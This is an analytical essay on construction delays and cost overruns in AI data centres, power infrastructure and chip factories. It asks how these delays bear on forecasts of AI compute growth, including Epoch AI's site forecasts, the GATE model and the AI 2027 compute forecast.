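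Their record of spotting delays early is better evidence. They say that before CoreWeave reported its results for the third quarter of 2025, they warned clients that its supplier, Core Scientific, would be late. Core Scientific had planned to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of that year, including capacity in Denton, Texas. In Epoch AI's data, the Denton site had 67 MW of IT power at the end of 2025 and reached 262 MW the following July.

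Their most detailed case is a data centre in New Jersey that DataOne is building for Nebius, another seller of computing power. In March 2025, DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months, using prefabricated parts. The shell went up very quickly, but some suppliers delivered late, and installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer than building the shell. SemiAnalysis estimates that the 50 MW was complete in January or February 2026, after ten or eleven months, an overrun of at least 150%. Knuhtsen and colleagues still call the project very fast by the industry's standards. DataOne had also promised 100 MW by the end of 2025, but Epoch still estimated the site at 50 MW in July 2026.

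Knuhtsen and colleagues say that experienced operators usually allow for such problems in their schedules and newcomers often don't. If so, a forecaster needs at least two reference classes for data centres, and Ansar's and Sightline's figures, which combine both groups, may not describe either well.

### A test of five forecasts

Some forecasts can be checked directly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (4 November 2025) estimated when five sites would reach 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads as well as the computing hardware. The dates, all in 2026, were January for New Carlisle, February for Colossus 2, March for Microsoft's site at Fayetteville, Georgia (which it called borderline), May for Meta's Prometheus and July for Abilene.

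Epoch's later data give IT power, so the comparison needs a conversion. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the default is to multiply IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for others. Treating Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as hyperscalers gives these figures for facility power:

| Site | Factor | Last stage below 1 GW | First stage above 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
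| New Carlisle | 1.2 | 751 MW, 23 December 2025 | 1,092 MW, 23 March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.4 | 686 MW, 6 April 2026 | 1,324 MW, 15 June 2026 |
| Fayetteville | 1.2 | 763 MW, 14 June 2026 | none listed |
| Prometheus | 1.2 | 942 MW, 30 October 2026 (projected) | 1,025 MW, 28 January 2027 (projected) |
| Abilene | 1.4 | 865 MW, 10 September 2026 | 1,154 MW, 1 November 2026 |

None of the five met its forecast date. The next table compares each delay, measured from the middle of the forecast month, with the time remaining when Epoch made the forecast and with the whole planned period from land clearing to 1 GW.

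| Site | Forecast | Delay | Share of remaining time | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 2.2 months | 93% | 9% |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | up to 3.9 months | 117% | 34% |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | not reached | – | – |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 8.5 months | 134% | – |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 3.6 months | 43% | 14% |

Prometheus has no figure for total time because it began as an ordinary data centre in 2017 and Meta converted it in 2025. Its delay is also partly due to a change in what Epoch counted. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 Epoch removed six buildings from its count for the site, after an industry expert told it that they did not house the AI hardware it had assumed. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives Epoch's earlier projection, in which the site grew from 319 MW to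 more than 1,360 MW by late 2026. If the removed buildings account for roughly the original 319 MW, that leaves about 1,040 MW, almost the same as the current projection of 1,025 MW. With those buildings still counted, Prometheus would have passed 1 GW between August and October 2026, roughly three to five months late.

Fayetteville may not be delayed. Epoch's September 2026 data list no more than 636 MW of IT power there, which is 763 MW of facility power, or 890 MW with the higher conversion factor. Either Microsoft built less than Epoch expected or Epoch had overestimated the design.

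Abilene is the clearest case. In April 2026, Epoch moved its estimated date for the last two buildings from July to November, after a post by Oracle implied that only two buildings were running. A month earlier, Oracle had insisted that the site "remains on schedule" and that any claim of delay was inaccurate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion*. Oracle may have been right by its own schedule, which outsiders can't see. But the fourth building was due by late March, according to a regulatory filing, and Epoch estimates that it started running in late May. Here, the size of the delay depends on the baseline as much as it did at Sydney.

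(The same reports covered the decision by Oracle and OpenAI not to expand the campus. Epoch now lists an expansion at Abilene for Microsoft, with 672 MW due in November 2027. What looks like a cancellation can be a change of tenant.)

The later dates in this test are estimates too, and Epoch keeps revising them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that on 28 October 2026 Epoch raised its figure for Abilene from 421 MW to 618 MW of IT power. Epoch now dates that stage to 10 September, when Oracle told investors that six buildings were ready. The November date for the last two buildings and the March date for New Carlisle are extrapolated from earlier buildings. Epoch says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If New Carlisle had 1.4 times the estimated 751 MW in December 2025, it had already passed 1 GW and was early.

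The choice of conversion factor matters less. In November 2025, Epoch was using a typical factor of 1.3. Applying that to every site leaves the dates for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene unchanged, because each passed the threshold in a large step.

As a share of total time, the delays in the three complete cases range from 9% to 34%, well within the record for other large projects. But this measure makes the forecasts look better than they were, because it includes time that had already passed when they were made. By November 2025, for example, nine-tenths of New Carlisle's planned time was over. Measuring delays as a share of the remaining time corrects for this, but the result is unstable when little time remains. New Carlisle's figure falls from 93% to 58% if Epoch meant the last day of January.

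As a rough check, we can apply Flyvbjerg's rule of thumb for projects under way, which scales the uplift to the part still to come. The rule is meant for budgets, but assuming it also works for time, an uplift of 45%, the average delay for railways, would have added about one month to the forecast for New Carlisle, a month and a half for Colossus 2, and almost four months for Abilene. All three forecasts would have been more accurate, though Abilene's would have been about five days too late and the other two a month or more too early.

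Five sites are a small sample, and Epoch made all the forecasts with one method, so the errors could share a cause. Still, it is striking that all five forecasts were too optimistic, because Epoch has no data centre to promote, could see the construction from above, and was mostly forecasting sites that were well advanced. Buehler's observers, by contrast, were too pessimistic about other people's work. One likely reason for Epoch's optimism is that it relied partly on permits and company disclosures. Its estimate for Colossus 2 matches xAI's own projection of 12 months from start to 1 GW.

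### Costs

There is much less public evidence about whether AI data centres cost more than planned. Epoch publishes a cost for each site, but its figures for Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 all come to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Epoch evidently multiplies capacity by a standard price, so a site that cost twice its budget would look the same in its data as one that met it.

Comparing such a figure with an announced budget can mislead. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) describes New Carlisle as an $11 billion campus. Epoch estimates that what was there in October 2026 cost $39.3 billion, an apparent overrun of 257%. But Epoch includes chips and other computing hardware, which typically make up about two-thirds of the total. Without them, its estimate is about $12.5 billion for 1,037 MW of IT power. The equivalent for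 the 1,925 MW it expects in 2028 is about $23 billion.

That would be an overrun if the $11 billion was meant to cover the buildings for the whole campus, which may then be costing twice as much as planned. If it was meant only for a first phase, the campus has simply grown. Amazon's design also has no external cooling equipment, so Epoch's standard price may be too high for it. Settling the question would require a breakdown of Amazon's figure, and private companies have little reason to publish one.

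Large cost overruns would be unsurprising, because delay is so expensive. Ansar says a three-month delay can wipe out a data centre's net present value, meaning its expected profit in today's money. So companies have good reason to pay more to open sooner, as Olympic hosts do. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention that hyperscalers have been paying inflated wages and housing workers on site in Abilene.

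### Fast and late

For Colossus 1, xAI installed 100,000 graphics processors in a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. People often cite it as proof of how quickly AI companies can build. Epoch AI estimates its IT power in early September 2024 at 139 MW, which is about 195 MW of facility power.

xAI used an existing factory building and ran the site on gas power instead of waiting for a full grid connection, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The 122 days therefore leave out much of the work that takes time at other sites. There is also no published plan to compare them with, so they don't establish whether the project was early or late.

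Colossus 2 is a better guide to larger sites. xAI also built it from an existing warehouse, which it bought in March 2025. Six months later, Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that 200 MW was running and that a gigawatt was possible in about three more months. Epoch dates the first 239 MW of IT power to October 2025 and the 946 MW stage to June 2026.

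Even so, Colossus 2 took at most 15.5 months from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power, compared with about 25 months at New Carlisle and 29 at Abilene. It was the quickest of the three to build despite having the largest overrun as a share of total time. A forecaster who believed xAI's projection of 12 months would have been wrong by less than four months, but would have been wrong by about 13 months at New Carlisle and 17 at Abilene if they had assumed that any site of that size would take 12 months.

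## Power supply and chip factories

The power plants, grid connections and chip factories that data centres depend on can take much longer to build than the data centres themselves. Some of these projects finish years late. Others take years but finish on time, which affects a forecast differently.

### Long waits and missed dates

An overrun is measured against the quoted delivery time, so a long lead time is not in itself an overrun. If a manufacturer quotes 144 weeks for a transformer and delivers it in week 144, the buyer waits almost three years, but the overrun is zero. A pump quoted at 30 weeks and delivered in week 45 arrives much sooner, but its overrun is 50% because the supplier's estimate was too optimistic.

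An AI forecast can be wrong because it omits a known lead time or because projects run late, and the two errors need different corrections. A modeller who left out the wait for a power transformer should add 144 weeks. Adding a 40% uplift as well, because large projects run late, would make the forecast more than a year too slow if the manufacturer delivers on time.

Lead times can also lengthen between the plan and the order. A developer may allow 80 weeks for a transformer because the last one took 80, then find that the factory is booked for the next 144 weeks. The project will finish later than planned because the developer misjudged the market for transformers rather than the difficulty of the work.

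### Electricity projects by technology

The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and two colleagues, Nugent and Gilbert, collected data on 401 power plants and transmission projects built in 57 countries between 1936 and 2014. Their paper *Construction cost overruns and electricity infrastructure* reports that planners underestimated the cost of three projects in four, and that only 39 projects came in exactly on budget. Another of their papers, *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure*, reports an average overrun of 66.3%.

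Nuclear reactors account for most of that average. The sample's 180 reactors had an average cost overrun of 117%, according to *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors* by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues. Reactors therefore contribute 180 × 117 / 401, or about 53 of the 66 percentage points. The other 221 projects must have overrun by about 25% on average.

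A 2025 study by Sovacool and Hanee Ryu covers 662 energy projects and finds a lower average cost overrun of about 40%. Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls* gives most of its results by technology. The fullest schedule figures come from Flyvbjerg and Budzier's 2019 report on a Canadian dam, *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project*. They measured from the decision to build to the start of commercial operation.

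| Technology | Average cost overrun, 401 projects | Average cost overrun, 662 projects | Average schedule overrun (Flyvbjerg and Budzier) | Share finishing late (Flyvbjerg and Budzier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 117% | 102.5% | 65% | 93% |
| Hydroelectric | 71% | 36.7% | 44% | 80% |
| Thermal (coal, oil, gas) | 13% | 9.7% | 36% | 76% |
| Wind | 8% | 5.2% | 22% | 64% |
| Transmission | – | −3.6% | 8% | 12% |
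| Solar | 1% | −2.2% | 0% | 22% |

These sources agree partly because they share data. The 2014 averages for nuclear, thermal, wind and solar are identical to those in the Oxford Global Projects brochure, which very probably took them from Sovacool's data. The 2025 study has the same lead author as the 2014 study and starts in the same year, so it probably includes many of the same projects, which makes it a weaker check on the brochure than it first appears.

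Gilbert and colleagues also count interest as part of the cost. A reactor that opens late accrues more interest, so the delay causes some of its cost overrun.

Gas plants matter most for AI in the next few years, and the thermal row shows that cost overruns are a poor guide to delays. Thermal plants exceeded their budgets by only about 10% in the latest study, but three in four were late in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, and the average schedule overrun across all thermal plants, late or not, was 36%. With an average overrun, a plant planned for 30 months would take about 41. The row also includes coal and oil plants, so the average delay for gas alone could be quite different.

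Projects with similar percentage overruns can have delays of very different lengths. According to Power Magazine, nuclear and geothermal projects had schedule overruns of 64% and 58.8% in the 2025 study. But pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk* (2025) gives average delays of 35 months for nuclear and 11 for geothermal. The delays differ this much because geothermal plants have much shorter schedules to begin with.

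Sovacool's team also tested whether larger projects have worse cost overruns. According to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, larger dams had larger overruns, reactors had overruns at every size, and larger thermal, wind, solar and transmission projects had fewer. In *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*, Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent concluded that financing, partnerships, modularity and accountability may matter more than technology.

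In the 2025 study, by contrast, cost overruns grow sharply above 1,561 MW. But the largest projects are typically dams and reactors, so the threshold may partly reflect project type rather than size.

Solar's good record comes from small projects, which averaged 39 MW of capacity in the 2014 data. A data centre that draws 1 GW around the clock would need many batteries and about 4 GW of panels, if the panels produce a quarter of their maximum output on average. That is about a hundred projects of that average size. Developers could build them side by side, but few have tried anything that large for one customer.

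Transmission lines are the clearest example of projects that can finish on schedule and still delay others that depend on them. Only 12% finished late in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data. Yet Power Magazine reports that the United States completed 322 miles of high-voltage lines in 2024, against a government target of 5,000 miles a year. Overruns are measured from the decision to build, so they exclude the years a utility spends beforehand on routes, permits and objections.

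### Vogtle

Units 3 and 4 at Plant Vogtle, near Augusta, Georgia, were the first reactors built from scratch in the United States in more than three decades. In April 2008, the owners signed a construction contract with a consortium that included Westinghouse, the reactor's designer. The contract guaranteed completion of Unit 3 in April 2016 and Unit 4 in April 2017, according to Power Magazine's *How the Vogtle Nuclear Expansion’s Costs Escalated*. The state regulator approved construction in March 2009, which is a reasonable date for the decision to build.

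| | Guaranteed completion | Commercial service | Delay | Schedule overrun from March 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | April 2016 | July 2023 | 87 months | 102% |
| Unit 4 | April 2017 | April 2024 | 84 months | 87% |

The dates of commercial service come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2024). Both overruns are well above the nuclear average of 65%.

The cost is less certain. In August 2008, the owners estimated a total of $14.3 billion. WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia* reports an Associated Press calculation of $31 billion for the owners, plus $3.7 billion that Westinghouse paid them to leave the project. The overrun is therefore 117% without the Westinghouse money and 143% with it, before adjusting for inflation. S&P Global (2024) notes that any total is hard to establish because the owners' financing costs differ.

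The guarantee made the contractor liable for damages if the work was late, but it did not make the date more accurate. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017 with the reactors half built, and the owners took over a project that was already years behind.

According to Power Magazine's chronology, an independent monitor reported that the project was two months behind in June 2011 and a full year behind by December 2012. Workers had installed steel reinforcement wrongly in the foundation of Unit 3, and agreeing on a remedy with the nuclear regulator took until October 2012. The design relied on factory-made sections, which should have brought some of the benefits of repetition, but the factory in Louisiana couldn't make them well enough or fast enough.

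Later forecasts were better but still too optimistic. In August 2017, with a new construction manager, the owners expected Unit 3 in November 2021 and Unit 4 in November 2022. The units came into service 20 and 17 months after those dates, so the remaining work took 39% and 27% longer than forecast.

Some of the missed dates at Vogtle were targets for workers rather than forecasts. A filing with the Georgia Public Service Commission calls the site's work plan "aggressive" and describes a separate schedule that Georgia Power developed halfway through the project to allow for risks. Managers often give workers a date they don't expect to meet, hoping to finish sooner than they otherwise would. An outsider who uses that date as a forecast mistakes a target for what the managers expect.

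Vogtle came closest to its schedule among the six recent nuclear projects compared in Profundo's *Financing of new nuclear* (2024). It took 1.7 times as long as planned, while the six projects took, or will take, 2.6 times as long on average. An anti-nuclear group commissioned the study, and two of the projects were unfinished, but South Korea's completed Shin Hanul plant took 11.7 years instead of the planned 5.7. That delay is surprising because Locatelli describes Korean reactors as consistently taking five to six years and often finishing on time. He attributes their record to building nearly identical plants with the same suppliers.

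Two European reactors provide clearer evidence of optimism. Locatelli notes that the builders of Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France expected construction to take about five years. The seven French and German reactors in his table of predecessors had taken 11.4 years on average, and only one had taken less than seven. These figures were available before construction began. According to Profundo, Olkiluoto took 17.7 years and Flamanville was on track to take 17.1, so even a forecast based on the predecessors' average would have been about six years too short.

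New reactors hardly affect a forecast of AI over the next few years. A reactor approved today would open in about 2041 if it took as long as Vogtle's second unit. New reactors matter more for forecasts that cover decades, or that assume energy output can double quickly once AI systems manage construction.

### Turbines, transformers and the grid queue

Waits for equipment and connections affect data centres sooner. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, said in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with about 80 GW of orders and reserved production slots. That is about four years of output at the 20 GW a year it aimed to reach by mid-2026. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 144 weeks for the larger kind that connects a power station to the grid.

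Most of the four-year wait for a turbine is time spent in the queue rather than manufacturing time. If GE Vernova could double its output, it would clear the same backlog in two years. A buyer can open its data centre sooner by paying another customer for its slot, but this delays the other customer's power plant and leaves the total number of turbines unchanged. A forecaster of total computing power should therefore consider how many turbines the factories can make each year, as well as how long one buyer has to wait.

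New power plants also wait for permission to connect to the grid. Power Magazine, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reports that the American queue contains about 2,300 GW, almost twice the country's installed capacity. Solar and wind projects wait five years or more, up from two years in 2008.

Most of this capacity will never be built. Of the capacity in applications made between 2000 and 2019, 13% was running by the end of 2024 and more than three-quarters had been withdrawn, according to the laboratory's 2025 count. If the same share of today's 2,300 GW queue is built, that will add about 300 GW.

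The low share is poor evidence of optimism, because developers often apply in several places to find out where a connection is cheapest, intending to build in only one. But a forecaster who expected the whole queue to be built would overestimate new capacity nearly eightfold, a far larger error than any average overrun in the table above.

This queue is for generators. A data centre applies as a customer, as the developers behind the 410 GW of requests in Texas did, and waits for a separate study of whether the grid can serve it. It may also have to wait for some of the projects in the generator queue to connect.

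### Generating power on site

Data centre companies have a strong incentive to avoid the grid queue. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW data centre in the United States. A one-year delay costs it about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million. So it makes sense to pay twice the going rate for electricity to open a year earlier.

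(Their figure for a three-month delay is $178 million, less than 2% of the value. Ansar's claim that three months can wipe out a data centre's expected profit could hold only for one with a very thin margin.)

A company with its own gas turbines can open before the grid connection is ready, but it still has to wait for the turbines, an air pollution permit and a supply of gas. American law gives the authorities a year from receiving a complete application to decide on a permit for a major new source of pollution. A new pipeline needs its own permits, and the route can fail, as it did for Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

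If the company starts all of these at once, the total wait is only as long as the longest one. Suppose the grid connection would take five years, the turbines four, the pipeline two and the permit one. On-site power then saves a year. But if the company waits for the permit before ordering turbines, on-site power also takes five years and saves no time. A developer who orders turbines before choosing a site can save much more time, but risks having nowhere to put them.

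On-site plants also need spare machines, because they can't draw on the grid when one breaks down. If a campus needs ten turbines and each is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are available only 60% of the time. With twelve turbines, at least ten are available 98% of the time. Going without the grid therefore increases demand for turbines and lengthens the queue for every buyer.

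Some companies avoid the longest queue by using many small engines, fuel cells or turbines derived from aircraft engines. These usually cost more to run, but many data centres could afford them at the prices above. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large American data centre takes 24 months from approval to running its first chips. They say this is shorter than the typical wait for a grid connection because the estimate allows for on-site power.

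The 24 months exclude early work on land and permits, and cover only the first chips, not the full site. Lead times also vary by country. The same data centre would take about 34 months in Britain and 42 in Germany, mainly because of the grid and the authorities. A German project that takes 42 months is evidence of optimism only if its developer planned for less.

### From an empty shell to working chips

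A company could count any of several dates as the opening of a chip factory, or fab. Builders first put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom, where filters remove nearly all dust from the air. Technicians then install the manufacturing machines, known as tools, and connect each one to power, ultrapure water, gases and exhaust systems. An advanced fab has many hundreds of tools, and some come from a single supplier with a waiting list.

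The next stage is qualification, in which engineers run test wafers, the discs of silicon on which chips are made, and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced process. Engineers can catch many faults along the way, but a fault that appears only in the finished chip takes another three months to correct and check. Customers then test the chips in their own products. The company raises output towards the fab's full capacity only after those tests, and the increase can take a year or more.

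A chip factory's apparent delay can vary by almost a year depending on which milestone counts as completion. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, held an opening ceremony at its first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, in February 2024 but didn't begin volume production there until that December.

After a fab makes an AI processor, another plant has to package it together with its memory, and most of the capacity for this is in Taiwan. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC celebrated the first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips made in Arizona, but the wafer still needed packaging before anyone could use the chips.

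### Four fabs

Four well-known fabs announced between 2020 and 2022 offer a comparison between the companies' first dates and what happened.

| Fab | Announced | First date for production | Outcome or later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | May 2020 | 2024 | Volume production in the last quarter of 2024 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | November 2021 | By the end of 2024 | Volume production in December 2024 |
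| Samsung Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | Second half of 2024 | Moved to 2026 |
| Intel Ohio, first fab | January 2022 | End of 2025 | Moved to 2030 or 2031 |

Both TSMC fabs met their original dates, a better record than most of the megaprojects in the earlier data. The Arizona result is less precise because the target was only "2024". If that meant January, the fab was up to 11 months late and took up to about 25% longer than planned, counting from the announcement.

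TSMC also had trouble building its Arizona factory. In July 2023, its chairman, Mark Liu, postponed production to 2025 because the company couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the chipmaking equipment. Production then started earlier than he had said.

Samsung and Intel chose to make the two long delays, rather than finding that the factories took twice as long to build as expected. Samsung had no major customer for Taylor until July 2025, when it signed a $16.5 billion contract with Tesla, and earlier press reports blamed the slow progress on the lack of customers. Intel said in February 2025 that it was slowing the work in Ohio to match demand and manage its spending, after losing almost $19 billion the previous year.

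These companies were still too optimistic, but about sales. That kind of error doesn't carry over to a takeoff forecast, because a takeoff would create enormous demand for chips, and a fab would be unlikely to stand empty for lack of customers.

Subsidies complicate this account. When Intel announced the Ohio site, it warned that the project's scope and pace would depend heavily on money from the CHIPS Act, a subsidy law that Congress had not yet passed. An early date strengthened the case for the law, much as a low estimate helps a city win a transport grant. A company with technical problems can also find it convenient to blame demand.

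Some evidence suggests that Intel's date was too early in any case. Intel planned to start construction in late 2022 and production at the end of 2025, about three years later. TSMC, which has far more experience making chips for other companies, started construction in Arizona in 2021 and took about three and a half years to reach production. At that pace, construction alone might have made the Ohio factory six months late, and decisions about money and demand account for the other four or five years.

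The same forces delayed TSMC's second fab in Arizona and then sped it up. In December 2022, the company promised production in 2026. In January 2024, Liu postponed it to 2027 or 2028 and said the plans depended partly on how much the American government would pay. As orders for AI chips grew, TSMC brought the work forward, and in January 2026 it expected volume production in the second half of 2027. That would be at least six months later than first promised, but the builders don't seem to have been the main cause of the delay.

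Four fabs are too few to give a reliable average, and TSMC is the most experienced builder in the industry. Kumamoto was also an easier project because it makes older types of chip with processes TSMC had used for years. A newcomer with an unproven process would probably do worse, as inexperienced data centre developers do.

Even the fabs finished on schedule took years. Kumamoto took 37 months from announcement to volume production, and the first Arizona fab took 53 to 55. If AI companies suddenly wanted twice as many chips, TSMC could give them capacity that now serves phones and laptops and get more output from its existing tools. Any further increase within three years would have to come mostly from fabs already under construction.

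## What takeoff models assume about construction

Megaproject overruns count against a takeoff model only if its construction times come from the kind of plans that usually prove too optimistic. Some models use such plans, but one of the most detailed economic models uses the time that completed chip factories took to build, and the best-known scenario includes no construction time for data centres or power plants.

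### A price in place of a wait

Several current models build on a framework that Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published in 2023. It treats computing power, or compute, as the main driver of AI progress. In the framework, AI systems can do a larger share of human tasks when they are trained with more compute and more efficient algorithms. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses this link and adds a model of the whole economy, in which the extra output from AI helps pay for more chips, data centres and research.

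Nobody in GATE waits for a building to go up. New compute arrives as soon as someone pays for it, but the price rises steeply with the speed of expansion. Let g be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. Dividing GATE's cost formula by the normal price of the same hardware gives

price multiple = ((1 + a·g)^χ − 1) / (χ·a·g)

where a is a timescale in years and χ sets how steeply costs rise. By default, a is 2 and χ is 4. Adding 10% to the stock in a year then costs 1.3 times the normal price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times. (The paper's own illustration seems to contain a slip. It says that with a = 1 and χ = 2, investing 100% of the stock's value in a year would lose about 70% of the money to these costs. The formula gives a loss of 27%.)

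The two-year timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Those are actual durations, so they already include construction delays. The value of χ is based only on the GATE modellers' judgement that the supply of AI chips must be harder to expand than that of ordinary machinery, for which they use an exponent of 2.

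Two years could still be too short for the factories that matter. The sample covers three decades and counts time only from the start of construction. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from that point. The modellers allow for a range of one to four years.

A more serious problem is that a high price can't fully substitute for a delay. GATE starts with $200 billion a year of spending on compute and a stock for running AI that would cost about $10 billion at the normal price. If that is the whole stock, the formula implies that people add compute at a rate of 128% of the stock a year. Subtracting the 30% that wears out leaves enough growth to multiply the stock by 2.7 in a year. That is close to what the largest AI supercomputers have achieved, so the friction is about right at the start.

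GATE's formula slows the buildout too little if people spend far more. In a later article on lead times, Epoch AI itself calls GATE's result that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI today "dubious". If all of that went on hardware, the formula would have compute arriving at 545% of the existing stock a year, starting immediately. No amount of money could achieve this, because the factories to make the chips don't exist. Epoch AI acknowledges in the article that GATE doesn't explicitly model steps that have to happen one after another. GATE's buildout is therefore too fast in such cases, and the model needs a delay between paying for compute and having it rather than an uplift for optimism.

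The GATE paper presents the model as a tool for exploring scenarios and lists the cost of expanding quickly among its highly uncertain inputs. It says that some omissions, such as possible shortages of training data, make its projected growth too fast, while others, such as AI's effect on research outside AI, make it too slow. It does not call the results an upper bound.

### A forecast built from chip production

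*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its hardware figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). Dean expects the world's stock of compute to grow 2.25 times a year, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

That rate has two parts. Chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, which extends a past trend, and manufacturers produce 1.65 times as many each year. The production figure draws on company plans. TSMC had announced that it would expand its capacity for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, by a factor of 1.6 a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to double its capacity each year instead, since it had reportedly managed a factor of 2.5 in 2024. He then divided by 1.2, because newer chips are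 harder to make, to get 1.65. He treated high-bandwidth memory the same way, starting from a supplier's projection of 1.6.

The two adjustments nearly cancel out. Growth of 1.65 times a year multiplies production by 4.5 over three years, while the announced rate of 1.6 would multiply it by 4.1. This part of the forecast therefore follows the suppliers' figures in practice, and the argument's premise holds for it.

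New chip factories hardly matter before 2028 in Dean's forecast. AI chips used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023, so the company could make many more by giving AI a larger share. Fab construction affects the forecast only after 2027, when Dean expects a shortage of advanced capacity to slow growth in chip production from 1.65x to about 1.25x a year.

Dean's model includes no construction time for data centres or power plants. He multiplies the number of chips by the power each one needs, which gives 15 GW for 2025 and 62 GW for 2027. This assumes that builders will have another 47 GW ready when the chips arrive. He calculates that the American part would be about 3.5% of the country's total generating capacity, but he doesn't compare it with how fast utilities can connect new sites.

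A comparison with a Goldman Sachs forecast suggests that leaving this out did not make Dean's forecast wildly fast. *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) expects only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time, yet it forecasts that American data centres' demand for power will rise by 35 GW between 2025 and 2027. Dean's equivalent figure is about 39 GW, if five-sixths of his new capacity is in the United States, as in his total for 2027. The comparison is rough, because Dean counts only AI while the bank counts every kind of data centre, and the bank's figure is also a forecast. But it shows that someone can expect widespread delays and still expect growth almost as fast as Dean's. Delays reduce the share of announced projects that opens on time, and Dean didn't forecast total compute from a list of announced projects.

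Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's figures but also uses announced data centre projects, past growth rates and supply bottlenecks. Including announced projects makes the forecast more exposed to developers' optimism than Dean's.

Dean describes his section on chip production as "uncertain but informed" and says it is largely independent of the *AI 2027* story. He is less confident in his estimate of how the leading company would divide its compute among training, experiments and customers, which he calls a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

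### Four kinds of input

Six months after *AI 2027*, Dean returned to the subject with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (Patel and Dean, 2025). They give a lead time of about two years for a data centre of a gigawatt or more. They had read widely and called people in the industry, so this is an expert estimate rather than a company's plan or a measured average. The table classifies it alongside the other inputs.

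| Input | Where it appears | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging capacity to grow 1.6 times a year | Dean | Company plan |
| Two years to build a gigawatt data centre | Patel and Dean | Expert lead time |
| Chips to improve 1.35 times a year | Dean | Realised trend |
| 1.6 to 2.2 years to build a chip factory | GATE | Realised durations |
| At most 2 × 10^38 operations a year worldwide | GATE | Physical limit |

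Planners' optimism directly enters a model only through company plans and expert lead times. An expert lead time is harder to judge than a company plan, because the expert may be either recalling how long past projects took or estimating how long a project should take. Patel and Dean's lead time of two years looks sound, because the three gigawatt-scale sites whose construction can be dated from land clearing took about 15 to 29 months.

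The argument from overruns tends to overlook that company plans can also be too low. TSMC has good reason to expand cautiously, since an idle production line is expensive. Patel and Dean say that for several years the large cloud companies and AI developers have repeatedly wanted more compute than they had planned for. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough*, the consultancy Creative Strategies' review of earlier forecasts, now puts the 2027 market for AI processors at $720 billion, compared with an old figure of $125 billion. That is a forecast of sales, which depend on prices as well as quantities, and it doesn't show whether any building opened on time. But a modeller who had copied the industry's plans a few years ago would probably have forecast too little compute.

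GATE sets a physical limit on computing that is based on heat and doesn't depend on construction schedules. It assumes that computing can use at most 1% of the energy the Earth gives off each year, and multiplies this by the estimated maximum efficiency of chips of the current type. The starting stock is about 10^28 operations a year, so even if it grew 2.5-fold each year, it would take 26 years to reach the limit. Even a large error in the limit would therefore make no difference to a forecast for 2030.

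### Counting the same delay twice

Realised trends are the most important case because so many forecasts extend one. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 systems and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they first became operational. Between 2019 and early 2025, these systems' performance doubled every nine months and their power needs doubled every year.

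The dates in this data are when systems started running, not when their owners had promised them, so they already include any delays. If every system was eight months late, on-time delivery would have moved the curve eight months earlier without changing its slope. Delaying a forecast based on the observed curve by eight months would therefore count the delay twice, and would cut the predicted performance at any given date by a factor of 2^(8/9), or 1.85.

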